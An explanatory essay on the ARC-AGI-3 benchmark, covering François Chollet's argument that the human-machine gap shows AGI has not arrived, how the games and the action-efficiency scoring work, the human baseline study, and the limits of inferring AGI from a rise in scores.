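# François Chollet's case that ARC-AGI-3 will signal the arrival of AGI

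## What Chollet said in spring 2026, and what has happened since

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small video games that the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit, released on 25 March 2026 as a test for artificial intelligence (AI). The games come without instructions, but people who had never seen them could work out the rules and win, mostly within minutes. The best AI models at the time scored below 1%. François Chollet, the researcher who designed the test, said that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would not have arrived as long as such a gap remained, and that a rapid rise in scores would be real progress toward it.

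### Benchmarks, frontier models and AGI

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, with a scoring rule, that researchers use to compare AI systems. Many benchmarks resemble exams, some of them at doctoral level. AI companies publish their scores when they release a new model, and the top scores are often very close. In Mark Sullivan's Fast Company feature, *This new benchmark could expose AI's biggest weakness* (2026), Andy Konwinski, whose Laude Institute gave $25,000 to the ARC Prize, complained of a "rat race" for half a percentage point. Once the leading systems all score close to the maximum, the benchmark no longer separates them, and researchers call it saturated.

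A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models available at a given date. The date matters here. When ARC-AGI-3 came out, the foundation tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and xAI's Grok 4.20. All four companies had released stronger models by the autumn.

AGI has no agreed definition, and much of the later dispute depends on which one people use. Sullivan gave a common definition, that an AGI is a system that can do "most economically valuable work" that humans perform. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's technical paper, defines an AGI as a system that can learn any skill that people can learn, with no more effort than they need. A system that could do every existing office job, but only after training on millions of examples of each, might well satisfy the common definition, which is about output. It would fail the foundation's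 definition, which is about learning, if a new job came along and the system needed ten thousand times as much practice as a new employee.

On its *ARC-AGI Series* page, which explains the thinking behind its tests, the ARC Prize foundation calls automating most valuable work "a useful goal" but "an incorrect measure of intelligence". It argues that a developer with unlimited training data can "buy" as much skill as it likes on any particular task, which hides how well the system copes with something new. The foundation also gives a shorter definition there, a system that can "match the learning efficiency of humans". The two definitions differ slightly. A machine that learned grid puzzles as fast as people do, and nothing else, would have human learning efficiency in one narrow domain, but the words "any skill" in the longer definition rule it out.

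### Chollet, Knoop and the ARC Prize Foundation

Chollet first became widely known for Keras, a software library that simplifies building deep learning models. His 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, taking into account what it knew beforehand and how much experience it needed. Under this definition, a program's chess strength is little evidence of its intelligence without knowing how many games it needed to reach that level. The paper also introduced a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, which is the source of "ARC" in all the later names.

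Chollet suspected that existing methods could not easily beat the test, and in 2020 he checked this with a public contest on Kaggle, a machine learning competition website. It drew 913 teams. The winner solved about 20% of the hidden tasks with a program that searched by brute force through combinations of hand-written operations. Lab42, a Swiss research non-profit, then ran two more contests with Chollet, and by 2023 the best score had risen only to 30%, according to ARC Prize's own timeline. Language models improved enormously on most other benchmarks during these years.

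Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the software company Zapier, joined Chollet in 2024 to launch a much larger contest, ARC Prize 2024, with over $1 million in prizes. The top entry scored about 53%, too low for the grand prize. The project became a non-profit foundation in 2025. Chollet and Knoop sit on its board as co-founders, and Greg Kamradt, who gave many of the interviews about ARC-AGI-3, is its president.

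The foundation that runs the test does not claim to be neutral. ARC Prize describes itself as "dedicated to accelerating the development" of AGI and as believing that AGI will take more than scaling up existing models, so it had a public position on how its test would eventually be beaten. But that position gave it no obvious reason to favor the large AI companies when their scores came in. Those companies evidently took the tests seriously, since by 2026 all four labs that the foundation counts as frontier labs included ARC scores in the technical summaries they publish with new models.

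### The three tests

All three tests rely on what psychologists call core knowledge, the basic notions people have from birth or pick up very early, such as objects, counting, simple geometry and cause. The designers leave out language, trivia and cultural symbols, so having read the whole internet should give a player no advantage.

In ARC-AGI-1, from 2019, the player sees a few pairs of coloured grids, each pair showing a pattern before and after a change. The player must work out the rule behind the change and apply it to a new grid. Every task has its own rule, so remembering earlier tasks helps little. A person needs about 30 seconds per task on average.

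*ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) kept the grids and made the rules harder. The player may have to combine several rules, apply them in the right order, or work out what a shape stands for within that one task. Kamradt estimated in Scientific American's *AI's Achilles Heel* that people solve such a task in "a minute or two", but the average in the foundation's technical paper is about five minutes.

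ARC-AGI-3 drops the worked examples. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and can use up to five keys, an undo button and clicks on individual cells. Nobody explains what the controls do or what counts as winning, so the player has to experiment, guess the goal, and then plan how to reach it through a series of levels that build on one another. The games are turn-based, so quick reflexes don't help. Players who finish in fewer actions score higher.

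Accounts of the size of ARC-AGI-3 vary. The launch announcement mentioned hundreds of games and thousands of levels, while Sullivan referred to more than a thousand "scenarios". The technical paper lists 135 games (the foundation calls them environments) in the finished benchmark. Anyone can play the 25 in the public set. The foundation uses another 55, the semi-private set, to test commercial models, and keeps the last 55 hidden for the prize competition. The larger figures may come from counting levels or unused candidates, since the foundation tested 414 candidate games on human volunteers.

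Scores on ARC-AGI-1 had already jumped before ARC-AGI-3 appeared. Ordinary language models did badly on the first test for years. Then, in late 2024, the first real headway came from OpenAI's o1 and o3, "reasoning models" that work through a problem at length before they answer. By the end of 2025, models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had passed 90%, as the games newsletter Push to Talk recounts in *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI*. Scores on ARC-AGI-2 were heading the same way. The foundation had some grounds for treating a jump in scores as news about AI in general, because the jump on ARC-AGI-1 had coincided with a new kind of model that soon proved useful for programming and much else.

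### The statements of March and April 2026

The claim that the test bears on the arrival of AGI predates the launch. In the summer of 2025 the foundation released a preview with three public games. On the preview's web page, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation wrote that machines still fell well short of people and added, "As long as that gap remains, we do not have AGI."

The full test followed on 25 March 2026. At an event in San Francisco that day, Chollet talked with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about measuring intelligence. "Humans score 100%. Frontier AI scores 0.26%," ARC Prize wrote in *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The human figure means that for every game, at least two of the ten or so people who tried it finished all the levels, though many testers did not finish. In the technical paper, the four frontier models scored between 0.10% and 0.50%.

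Fast Company published Sullivan's feature the same day. In it Chollet called the failure of advanced systems at something a child can do "a big red flashing light". A day later the magazine's AI newsletter published more of the conversation as *A top AI researcher explains the limitations of current models* (2026). There Chollet was careful about what success would mean. In the text that Fast Company Middle East reprinted, he said a system that solved the games in the right way would have "the right ingredients at a very small scale", but "you cannot say this is human level". A game takes five or ten minutes to learn, he said, whereas a person goes on learning for decades.

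On 8 April the news site Semafor ran a one-paragraph item on the test and Chollet's position. Semafor also noted that Nvidia's chief executive and the physicist who coined the term AGI had both recently said AGI was already here.

Across these reports Chollet's case comes down to three claims:

1. Most benchmarks reward knowledge more than reasoning, which makes them comparatively easy for models that have absorbed vast amounts of text.
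2. The gap between people and machines on simple, unfamiliar games shows that AGI has not arrived.
3. A rapid rise in scores on ARC-AGI-3 would represent real progress toward AGI.

The first claim is the best documented, in Chollet's own words over several years. The second appears most bluntly in the foundation's writing and in Kamradt's interviews; Chollet himself told Fast Company that "we're missing something" and that current models lack the human ability to work things out on the fly. The third comes from Semafor's paraphrase of what Chollet told Fast Company, which may not preserve his exact words or any qualifications. That matters because events would soon test the claim.

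Semafor's item also opened with a fourth and stronger idea, that the new test "will warn when true artificial general intelligence arrives". The wording is the reporter's, and the item attributed the idea to the foundation without quoting anyone. It may have come from the 2025 preview page, which said that "we can declare the arrival of AGI" once an artificial system matches the learning efficiency of humans. A reader could take this to mean that a test of learning efficiency would show when to make that declaration. But that is not what Chollet told Fast Company in March, and people at the foundation explicitly denied it. Lukas Donkers, the first game developer hired for the project, told Push to Talk that a saturated ARC-AGI-3 "doesn't mean we have AGI", although one could be very confident that we did not have it as long as the benchmark remained unsolved.

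According to Donkers, failing the test is strong evidence against AGI, but passing it leaves the question open. For the test to signal AGI's arrival, passing would also have to be strong evidence for AGI, and neither Chollet nor the foundation gave an argument that it was. This hardly mattered in April, when every frontier model was failing.

AI models scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 in March. In early September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% in a setup that let the model keep its hidden reasoning from one move to the next, and 62.7% in the ARC Prize Foundation's more minimal standard setup. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation called this "a major milestone" and added, "we are not claiming that it is AGI."

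## How ARC-AGI-3 works and how it is scored

The ARC-AGI-3 score compares the number of actions a model used with the number that people needed on their own first try, and the late levels of a game count for much more than the early ones. A score of 62.7% therefore does not mean that a model won 62.7% of the games, and a model can finish most of the levels and still score badly.

### One game from the first move

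The public game ls20 is a convenient example because it was also one of the three preview games of 2025 and several people have described it. The foundation gives each game a four-character code and keeps the working titles private, because a title could give away the goal. Sawtell-Rickson (2025) described the preview version in *ARC-AGI 3 2025 July Demo* after trying to program solutions by hand. The player looks down on a dark grey maze with a small blue and orange block in it and, near the top, a black box containing a white and blue symbol. A similar symbol is in the bottom-left corner of the screen. One upper corner has a row of tiny purple dots, and the other has three red squares.

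The player knows which controls the game accepts but not what they do. According to ARC Prize's *Actions* page, four of the five keys usually stand for directions and the fifth for interacting with things. Most games use only some of the controls. The player can also restart the current level with a reset, which counts as an action, according to *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026).

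When the player presses a key, the block moves and the row of purple dots gets shorter. After a few more presses, the player can guess that the block is their own piece and that the dots count their remaining moves. The foundation calls this exploration, meaning that the player has to act to get information. Rudakov, Shock and Cowley (2025) point out in *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* that the released games are deterministic. The same action in the same situation always has the same result, so experiments are reliable.

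Then the block passes over an odd-looking object in the maze, and the symbol in the far corner changes shape. The player now has to connect two things that are far apart on the screen. This is modelling, the second of the four abilities the foundation says it tests. A good model lets the player predict what another visit to the object will do before using an action on it.

Nothing marks the black box as the exit. The player may notice that the symbol inside it resembles the one in the corner, and guess that the two must match before the box will open. The foundation calls this goal-setting. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) explains that after each action the software reports only whether the game is unfinished, won or over, and how many levels the player has completed. A player can therefore hold a wrong idea about the goal for a long time, because the only sign of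 the mistake is the absence of a new level.

The player then has to plan and carry out a series of moves, visiting the changing object as often as necessary and reaching the box before the dots run out. If they run out, the level restarts. The red squares are probably lives, since the foundation's technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3*, mentions that the level has three.

Later levels keep the old rules and add new ones. Rudakov and colleagues report that in the preview version, level 2 introduced pickups that refill the player's moves, level 3 made the colour of the symbol matter as well as its shape, and by level 8 the player could see only part of the map. The finished version has seven levels. Planning gets harder because the player must reach the next stop and still have enough moves afterwards to get to the one after that.

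Other games have no piece to move around. In ft09 the player clicks cells to complete a pattern, and in vc33 the player shifts volume between containers until certain objects reach the right height. In tu93, a maze game, guards and moving patrols obstruct the player.

### What the designers allowed

As written, the restriction to core knowledge is fairly strict. Designers may rely on objects that persist when hidden, on symmetry and the difference between inside and outside, on gravity and bouncing, and on the idea that some things act with a purpose. The ban on language and cultural symbols covers numbers, letters, recognisable pictures such as flowers or keys, and conventions such as green for "go".

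The games may also need other knowledge. Sawtell-Rickson found that the line of the ls20 program that reads the purple dots relies on several assumptions: that the dots stand for remaining steps, that they will stay in the same place, and that they will disappear over time. These assumptions came "naturally" to Sawtell-Rickson, but a newborn would not make them, and it seems likely that people who have played video games recognise a shrinking bar sooner than people who have not. The foundation did try to avoid similarities with existing games, and this seems to me only a minor breach of the restriction.

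A player can usually learn what such a bar means in a few key presses, so prior experience with games would help only a little.

Each game must also differ from the others. As a practical check, the team asked whether a single program could solve two games while being at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. If it could, the games were probably too alike. Every game needs several mechanics and at least six levels, starting with a deliberately easy tutorial. *Schema* (2026) counts 183 levels across the 25 public games, with six to ten in each.

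The two hidden sets are harder than the public set and mostly use different mechanics. The foundation designed them this way because of problems with the earlier tests. While checking Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on ARC-AGI-2, it noticed that the model's reasoning matched numbers to the right ARC colours, such as green for 3, although the prompt contained neither the colours nor the test's name. The foundation concluded that ARC data was well represented in the model's training. A developer could also generate millions of similar puzzles to train on, which would help with the hidden puzzles too if they resembled the public ones. ARC-AGI-2 had roughly ten public tasks for every private one, whereas ARC-AGI-3 has more than four private games for every public one. The foundation also keeps public-set scores off its official leaderboard. To show how little those scores prove, it released a program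 that scores 100% on the public games by replaying recorded human moves.

The other worry was that players could win by random search. *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025), ARC Prize's report on the first 30 days, admits that brute force could beat some of the early games. The winner of the preview contest, StochasticGoose, was a small neural network that learned which actions changed the picture and tried those more often. It completed 18 levels but took 255,964 actions.

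For the full test, the team let a program play at random for up to a million steps and required that it never complete a level beyond the tutorial. The team also mapped the situations a player could reach and estimated the chance of winning by luck, which was limited to 1 in 10,000 per level. The first level of ls20 is over that limit, at 1 in 355, but the designers accept lucky wins in tutorials, which count for little in the score.

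### The people behind the baseline

The foundation recruited members of the public and tested them in person in San Francisco, without mentioning ARC Prize or AI. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, published on 14 April 2026, reports 458 participants. The technical paper reported 486 six days later, and the foundation gave the number as about 500 in September. The counts are presumably from the same study at different stages or with different exclusions.

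A session lasted 90 minutes and paid $115 to $140, plus $5 for every game the participant finished. Participants attempted about nine games per session, once each, with a prompt to stop after 20 minutes and a hard limit of 30. The median attempt took 7.4 minutes. The bonus did not depend on the number of actions, so participants had little financial reason to use as few as possible.

The foundation recorded 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games. It counted only attempts of more than 30 actions and excluded sessions in which people rushed through with little effort. Both choices probably make the human results look slightly better. The technical paper gives ten testers per game, but the average is only about seven attempts per candidate, so some candidates must have had fewer than ten valid attempts. The public games had at least ten each, and one, lp85, had 54.

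A game could enter the benchmark only if at least two people independently finished all its levels. When a game failed this test, the team watched the replays to find where players got stuck, and the developer revised it. The claim that humans can solve 100% of the games is therefore true by construction. It shows that each game is possible for somebody without training, but not that a typical person can finish a typical game.

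According to the published figures for the public set, people made 342 attempts at the 25 games and completed every level in 145 of them (42%). All ten people who tried r11l finished it, but only two of 14 finished bp35. The foundation describes these games as the easier ones, so the rate on the hidden sets may well be lower.

The launch announcement's figures of 100% for humans and 0.26% for frontier AI are therefore not comparable. The AI figure comes from a formula that measures efficiency, and the average human tester would not have scored 100% under that formula.

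### From actions to a score

The foundation calls its measure Relative Human Action Efficiency. Only moves that the player submits to the game count as actions, so a model can reason for an hour or run calculations between two moves without lowering its score. The foundation acknowledges that time, computing power and risk are resources too, and calls the choice to reduce everything to one number "opinionated". It reasons that a player who understands a game needs far fewer actions than one who tries things blindly.

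For each level, let *h* be the human baseline and *a* the number of actions the AI used. Then

level score = (*h* / *a*)², up to a maximum of 1.15

If the human baseline for a level is 10 actions, an AI that also takes 10 scores 100%, one that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. If the ratio of baseline actions to the AI's actions were not squared, an AI that took twice as many actions as a person would score 50%, which the foundation considered too generous.

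The last of those examples could not occur in the foundation's own tests because, to save money, the foundation stops a model once it has used five times the baseline number of actions on a level. The model in the example would be cut off at 50 actions. The lowest score for a completed level in these tests is therefore 4%.

The technical paper gives a slightly different formula, which caps the ratio at 1.15 before squaring it. That would allow a level score of 132%, but the paper's text gives the maximum as 115%. *VISTA* (2026) and *Workspace Optimization* (2026), two papers on systems that play the games, give the formula from the official scoring software, which squares the ratio before capping it. An AI reaches the maximum under this formula with about 7% fewer actions than the baseline.

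Each game's score is a weighted average of its level scores, with weight 1 for level 1, weight 2 for level 2, and so on. An unfinished level scores zero. The total score is the plain average of all the game scores, so a game with ten levels counts as much as a game with six.

Here is an invented game with six levels, in which the AI gets stuck on the last:

| Level and weight | Human baseline | AI's actions | Level score | Weight × score |
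|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 20 | 25% | 0.25 |
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 100% | 2.00 |
| 3 | 30 | 25 | 115% (maximum) | 3.45 |
| 4 | 40 | 50 | 64% | 2.56 |
| 5 | 50 | 100 | 25% | 1.25 |
| 6 | 60 | unfinished | 0% | 0.00 |

The weights add up to 21 and the last column to 9.51, so the game score is 45.3%. The AI completed five of the six levels, or 83%. Finishing level 6 in 60 actions would have raised the score to 73.9%.

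A game score also cannot exceed the weighted share of levels completed. Here the AI completed only the first five levels, so it could have scored at most 15/21, or 71.4%, however efficiently it played them.

The same limit gives a rough idea of how people would score. Thirteen people played ls20. Six finished all seven levels, two stopped after five, one stopped after two, and four got no further than the first. Even if they had all matched or beaten the baseline on every level they completed, their average score would have been at most 56%. The median player, who completed five levels, could have scored at most 54%.

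### How the rule changed

The August 2025 preview used a simpler scoring rule, which compared an AI's actions on each level with a person's and averaged the results without squaring them. ARC Prize added the squaring and the level weights to its software on 9 March 2026, about two weeks before the launch.

At launch, the baseline was the second-best of ten first-time players, according to the news site The Decoder. The foundation left out the best player in case that result was a fluke. It changed the rule less than three weeks later. The 14 April entry in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) states that the baseline "now uses the median human per level (previously 2nd best human)". The same update raised the maximum level score from 100% to 115%.

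The foundation gave a reason for each change. On at least one level, an unlucky early choice could make the lowest action counts impossible to reach, so a baseline set by one very good run rewarded luck. Also, a player who easily beat the baseline on every level but one could not score 100% overall, because beating the baseline earned no extra credit.

The "median human" for a level is, in the foundation's more exact September wording, "the median action count among players who completed it". People who never finished the level are left out because they have no action count for it. When the number of finishers is even, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* specifies whichever of the two middle players took more actions, so the baseline is third place with either four or five finishers.

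The change made no difference on levels that only two or three people finished, because the baseline there is still the second-best player's result. The old and new baselines should therefore be the same on the final levels of five public games, including bp35, and these levels carry the most weight in their games. On other levels the effect could be considerable. If the second-best player needed 10 actions and the median finisher 14, an AI that took 20 would score 49% instead of 25%.

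Under the new rule, the higher maximum lets an AI score 100% without matching the baseline on every level. In a game with six levels, an AI that earns 115% on the first five can use about a quarter more actions than the baseline on the last and still score 100%. The foundation overlooked this in April when it wrote that a score of 100% means an AI has at least matched the baseline on every level.

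The foundation estimated that the changes added half a percentage point to scores. It also revised 15 of the public games on the same day. *Workspace Optimization* finds that the published baselines for those games rose from a total of 9,215 actions to 10,253, or 11%. The baseline for sc25 rose by 62%, and that for su15 fell by 36%. Scores from before and after 14 April are therefore not strictly comparable, but changes of this size could not raise a score from below 1% to 62.7%.

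## Chollet's argument from the gap between people and machines

Chollet bases his case on the definition of intelligence in his 2019 paper, which separates how efficiently a system learns new skills from how well it performs any one of them. This distinction is the reason the foundation counts actions on a first attempt, and the basis for its claim that a failed test shows the absence of AGI.

### Skill, learning and the 2019 definition

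A system can be very skilled and have no intelligence in this sense. In Sullivan's Fast Company feature, Chollet said that one can always get skill by "effectively just storing a lookup table of everything you need to do". A lookup table pairs every situation with the right response. Noughts and crosses has only 5,478 possible positions, so a table of them fits easily on a phone, and a program that follows it never loses. The table is useless on a board with four rows, but a child who knows the ordinary game can adjust in a minute or so. The program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying recorded human moves is also a lookup table.

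The formal definition, which ARC Prize quotes on its website, describes intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", with respect to priors, experience and generalisation difficulty. Priors are what the system already knows about a task when it starts, whether evolution or a programmer put it there. Experience is the useful information it receives while learning. Generalisation difficulty is how far the situations it finally has to handle differ from the ones it learned on. In simplified form,

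intelligence = average over tasks of (skill × generalisation difficulty) / (priors + experience)

The full formula also gives more weight to more valuable tasks and averages over different ways of teaching each one. Chollet measured the quantities with algorithmic information theory, in which the complexity of something is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Priors, for example, are the share of the shortest solution that the system contains at the start.

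Suppose that two programs learn a game equally well, each reaching a skill of 1, and that the generalisation difficulty is 0.5. Both start with priors of 0.1. The first program needs experience of 0.4 to learn the game, while the second needs 4.9 because it has to meet the same useful fact many times before it retains it. Multiplying skill by generalisation difficulty and dividing by the sum of priors and experience gives the first program 0.5/0.5, or 1, and the second 0.5/5, or 0.1. An observer who watched only the finished play could not tell them apart. If the second program's developers also let it practise on situations almost identical to the final test, reducing the generalisation difficulty to 0.05, its score would drop to 0.01 although it played as well as before.

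Nobody can calculate this for a real system, because no general method exists for finding the shortest program. The ARC tests are practical substitutes. In ARC-AGI-3, the restriction to core knowledge is supposed to give all players roughly the same priors. The differences between the public and hidden games keep the generalisation difficulty high, and the number of actions stands in for experience. In the technical paper, the foundation compares the fewest actions needed by someone who already understands a game with the fewest that people needed on a first run, and treats the difference as the actions used for exploring and learning. During the 2025 preview, ARC Prize found that persistent players reached the theoretical minimum only after practice.

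In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, one speaker questions the definition, doubting that the "sprawling intuitive notion of intelligence" comes down to the efficient learning of skills, but finds it hard to dispute that such learning is one manifestation of intelligence. That smaller concession is nearly enough for the gap argument, which requires only that a generally intelligent system cannot lack efficient learning. But if efficient learning is only part of intelligence, a system might have it and still lack something else, so a perfect score would be weaker evidence of AGI.

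### Why exam results are weak evidence about machines

Exams work reasonably well for comparing people. Medical students have similar brains and have studied for a similar number of years, so the ones who know most at the end probably learned most from each hour of study. In the 2019 formula, their priors and experience are about equal, so differences in skill reflect differences in intelligence. Exams work less well for comparing people with a language model that has trained on more text than a person could read in thousands of years. A good result shows that the model has the knowledge, but it is almost no evidence of how efficiently the model learned.

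The same reasoning explains how systems that handled supposedly "PhD-level" tasks, as Sullivan put it, could fail at puzzles that a child can do. For a machine, doctoral physics may well be easier than a simple puzzle, because thousands of textbooks and worked solutions cover the physics, while nobody has written anything about the puzzle. The two results look contradictory if one assumes, as is fair with people, that anyone who can do the physics can also solve the puzzle.

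Sullivan told Chollet that he would approach an unfamiliar game by thinking of similar situations and applying what he remembered. In a reply reprinted by Fast Company Middle East, Chollet said that models have "more knowledge than you do" but "very low ability to recombine that knowledge at test time", meaning while they work on a problem after training. The maze game ls20 illustrates this. A frontier model has encountered limited moves, matching symbols and remote switches many times in its training. But it has not read that this game combines them, so it has to work out how they fit together while playing.

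Some of the evidence for this comes from the models' reasoning logs. Kamradt told Push to Talk that models would misidentify a game as a famous one, such as Battleships or Pac-Man, and be unable to correct the mistake. The interviewer had seen a Google researcher's post about a log in which Gemini mistook one of the games for Activision tennis.

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* later studied the logs more systematically, covering the reasoning of two newer models, from OpenAI and Anthropic, on every public game. The foundation's staff wrote out a winning strategy for each game, had AI coding tools compare the models' reasoning with it, and checked the findings by hand. In the most common failure, a model correctly noticed a local effect, such as that a certain key rotated an object, but then formed a wrong theory of the whole game.

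This is close to what Chollet described, since the models had some of the right pieces but combined them wrongly. However, a player who kept forgetting the results of earlier moves might leave similar logs. The logs are therefore better evidence that the models failed to understand the games than that poor recombination caused the failure.

Chollet also overstated the contrast with people. "A human is never lost," he told Fast Company, but 58% of the human attempts at the public games ended with the game unfinished. The foundation went further in the technical paper, writing that human reasoning "is *not* bound by domain knowledge". Psychologists have known for decades that it partly is. In the Wason selection task, people choose which cards to turn over to check an if-then rule. Most get it wrong when the rule is about letters and numbers but right when it is about who may drink alcohol,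 although the logic is the same. People may still depend on familiar material much less than models do, but that is a difference of degree, and measuring it requires testing both.

By 2026 the foundation had limited its claim that models merely recite what they have read to language models without a reasoning step, which still did badly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026. It wrote that reasoning models could automate work in any domain if the underlying model knew enough about it and answers could be checked exactly. Programming meets both conditions, because programmers have published huge amounts of code and a computer can run tests on a new program. On this view the models do reason, but only where their training has prepared them. The claim that benchmarks reward knowledge more than reasoning therefore has to count practised methods of reasoning as knowledge, along with facts.

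That wider meaning lets in some benchmarks that contain no facts at all, including ARC's own. The technical paper describes how a developer could prepare a model for grid puzzles:

1. Ask the model to invent new puzzles similar to the public ones.
2. Have it solve them, and check the solutions automatically.
3. Train it on the reasoning that led to correct solutions, and repeat.

After training on millions of puzzles, the model would have little left to work out in the hidden ones. The foundation believed that something like this had happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, "either incidentally or intentionally". Its main evidence was the Gemini log with the unprompted colour codes. The log shows that the model was familiar with ARC data, but not how much of its score came from that familiarity.

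### From a failed test to the absence of AGI

With the foundation's definition of AGI, the gap argument is short:

1. An AGI can acquire any skill that a human can, as efficiently as a human can.
2. People can learn to win unfamiliar ARC-AGI-3 games within minutes and without training.
3. No existing AI system can learn to win them as efficiently as people do.
4. Therefore, no existing AI system is an AGI.

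The conclusion follows from the premises. If one property requires another, anything that lacks the second also lacks the first. A square must have four sides, so a three-sided figure is not a square, although a four-sided figure is not necessarily one.

One skill that people can acquire and a machine cannot is enough for Chollet's argument, so the games don't have to be important. The foundation went looking for tasks that AI systems fail, which would badly distort an estimate of how far machines are behind people overall but doesn't make a counterexample any less valid.

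On 14 April, ARC Prize published its human test results with the words "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt." The dataset supports the argument's premise about people. It cannot support the definition of AGI, because that is a choice, or the premise about machines, which needs separate tests.

Kamradt told Push to Talk that the foundation was making a "falsifiable claim" that we do not have AGI because humans can solve these problems and AI cannot. An experiment could falsify only the part about AI being unable to solve them. If a model learned the games as efficiently as people do, the argument would no longer show that we do not have AGI, but that might still be true for other reasons. Kamradt seems to have had this in mind, since he went on to describe AGI as AI "that can do anything a human can", which is much more than winning these games.

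Someone who defines AGI by economic output can accept all of Chollet's claims about the games and still reject his conclusion. Sullivan connected the two definitions by writing that AI agents will have to reason through unfamiliar situations to do most economically valuable work, so ability at the games should matter for that work too. This is plausible for some jobs, but it is an empirical claim about what work requires. It also makes the test only a piece of evidence for AGI, though the test is decisive under the foundation's definition. The foundation itself evidently thought that a great deal of automation could come before machines capable of highly efficient adaptation, since it expected agents to transform "eventually most of the economy" while such machines were still "well outside our reach".

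The word "any" in the foundation's definition is also a problem, because no individual can acquire every skill that some human can. A concert violinist may never learn graduate-level topology, however long they study, and 12 of the 14 people who tried the public game bp35 did not finish it. If failing at one learnable task showed a lack of general intelligence, no person would be generally intelligent.

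The foundation could reply that the standard is what humans in general can learn, and that an AGI has to match all of it. That is consistent, but no actual person would meet that standard. A more modest standard would require an AGI to learn roughly as wide a range of unfamiliar tasks as a typical person does, and about as quickly. One failure would then prove little, and the argument would need failures across many different games. In the spring of 2026, the frontier models did fail that broadly, scoring 0.5% or less across the 55 semi-private games, whereas people finished every level in 42% of their attempts at the easier public ones. These figures measure different things, but no reasonable adjustment would bring them close together. The choice between the two standards would have mattered much more if the models had scored 40%.

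The premise about machines is the easiest to challenge, because a low score shows that a model lacks an ability only if the test conditions allowed the model to use it. The foundation gave the models no tools. In the same five short sentences, it told each model that it was playing a game and should win, and what would happen to its reply. Kamradt's explanation was that smarter models need less help, and that "AGI is not going to need a harness at all". The human testers had received no strategies or outside tools either. Even so, the interviewer noted that the foundation had been getting pushback over these conditions.

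### What a rapid rise in scores would mean

Semafor paraphrased Chollet as telling Fast Company that "any rapid improvement in scores" would be real progress towards AGI. His own words in the Fast Company newsletter are more guarded. He said that solving the test "the right way, without brute forcing, without training on millions of games" takes "the ingredients of human intelligence but on a very small scale". Semafor's paraphrase omits these conditions on how the test is solved, and most of the argument depends on them.

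Chollet said that a system mainly needs two abilities. One is a small amount of world modelling, which means working out what causes what. The other is continual learning, because a player learns a concept on each level of a game and reuses it on the next while learning another. The player also has to explore and decide what to aim for, which Chollet compared to a child who has learned to crawl and now has to work out where to go. If models could not do these things in March and a later model could, AI would have gained abilities that an AGI must have. This is a good reason to call the change progress, provided that the later model won in the way Chollet meant.

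The first condition is that the games are new to both the model and the people who built it. The 2019 paper calls this developer-aware generalisation. The definition includes the developers because a programmer who has studied a game can write the solution into the system, in which case the programmer did the learning. The hidden games largely meet this condition, but the semi-private ones reach the AI companies' servers whenever the foundation tests a model, so the foundation admits a small risk of leaks.

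It is much harder to ensure that nobody prepared the model for this kind of game in general. A company could train a model on thousands of imitation ARC-AGI-3 games without seeing a hidden one. The model would then have more experience, and the hidden games would be more similar to that experience, so the same score would reflect less intelligence under the 2019 formula. The foundation promised to discount such gains, but only "to the extent possible", because it cannot inspect a company's training data.

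Instead it relied on two indirect safeguards. It tested only models on general sale, on the theory that a product with many uses has to be reasonably general. It also asked the companies whether they had trained on ARC and reported their answers. These rules would stop a company from submitting a special model that could only play the games, but not from adding many similar games to the training of a model it sells for general use.

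The line between general education and preparation for the test is also unclear. A child who has played dozens of board games picks up a new one faster, and nobody calls that cheating. Training a model on many varied games might likewise make it better at learning in unfamiliar situations of all kinds, which is the sort of progress Chollet was asking for. Or it might help only with small turn-based puzzles on a coloured grid. Finding out would require testing the model on something quite different.

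The earlier tests give some support to the idea that a jump in scores means progress. ARC Prize wrote in the launch announcement that these tests had "predicted and tracked major AI breakthroughs". ARC-AGI-1 is the best example. Kamradt told Scientific American that the progress of OpenAI's reasoning models on it had shown "a step-level change in what AI could do". Model size alone doesn't easily explain that jump, since models had been growing for years while their scores stayed low.

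ARC-AGI-2 is a weaker precedent. Summify's *François Chollet*, a machine-written summary of his Y Combinator interview, reports that he attributed models' saturation of the test to developers' use of training loops with automatic checking, which made the models more useful but not necessarily more intelligent in his sense. If the summary is accurate, Chollet himself thought that scores on an ARC test had recently risen fast for a reason other than greater intelligence. More useful models might still count as progress, but not the kind that the conditions in the Fast Company newsletter describe.

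The speed of a rise in scores does little to distinguish these explanations. A sudden jump after years of low scores suggests that something has changed, but developers also have good reason to prepare for a famous test with $2 million in prizes, and preparation can raise scores quickly too. It would help more to know how developers trained the model and whether it improved at the same time on unfamiliar tasks that no one had targeted.

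### Why failing and passing carry different weight

Chollet told Fast Company that a system that solved the games could not be called human-level, because the controls and screen are tiny, the rules are simple, and the causal models players must build are "dramatically simpler" than the ones people carry. In the technical paper, the foundation wrote that a system would beat ARC-AGI-3 by matching human action efficiency, averaged over the private games, on its first encounter with them. It did not say that such a system would be an AGI. It described the gap between AI and people as "definitionally a moving target" that would require new versions of the test.

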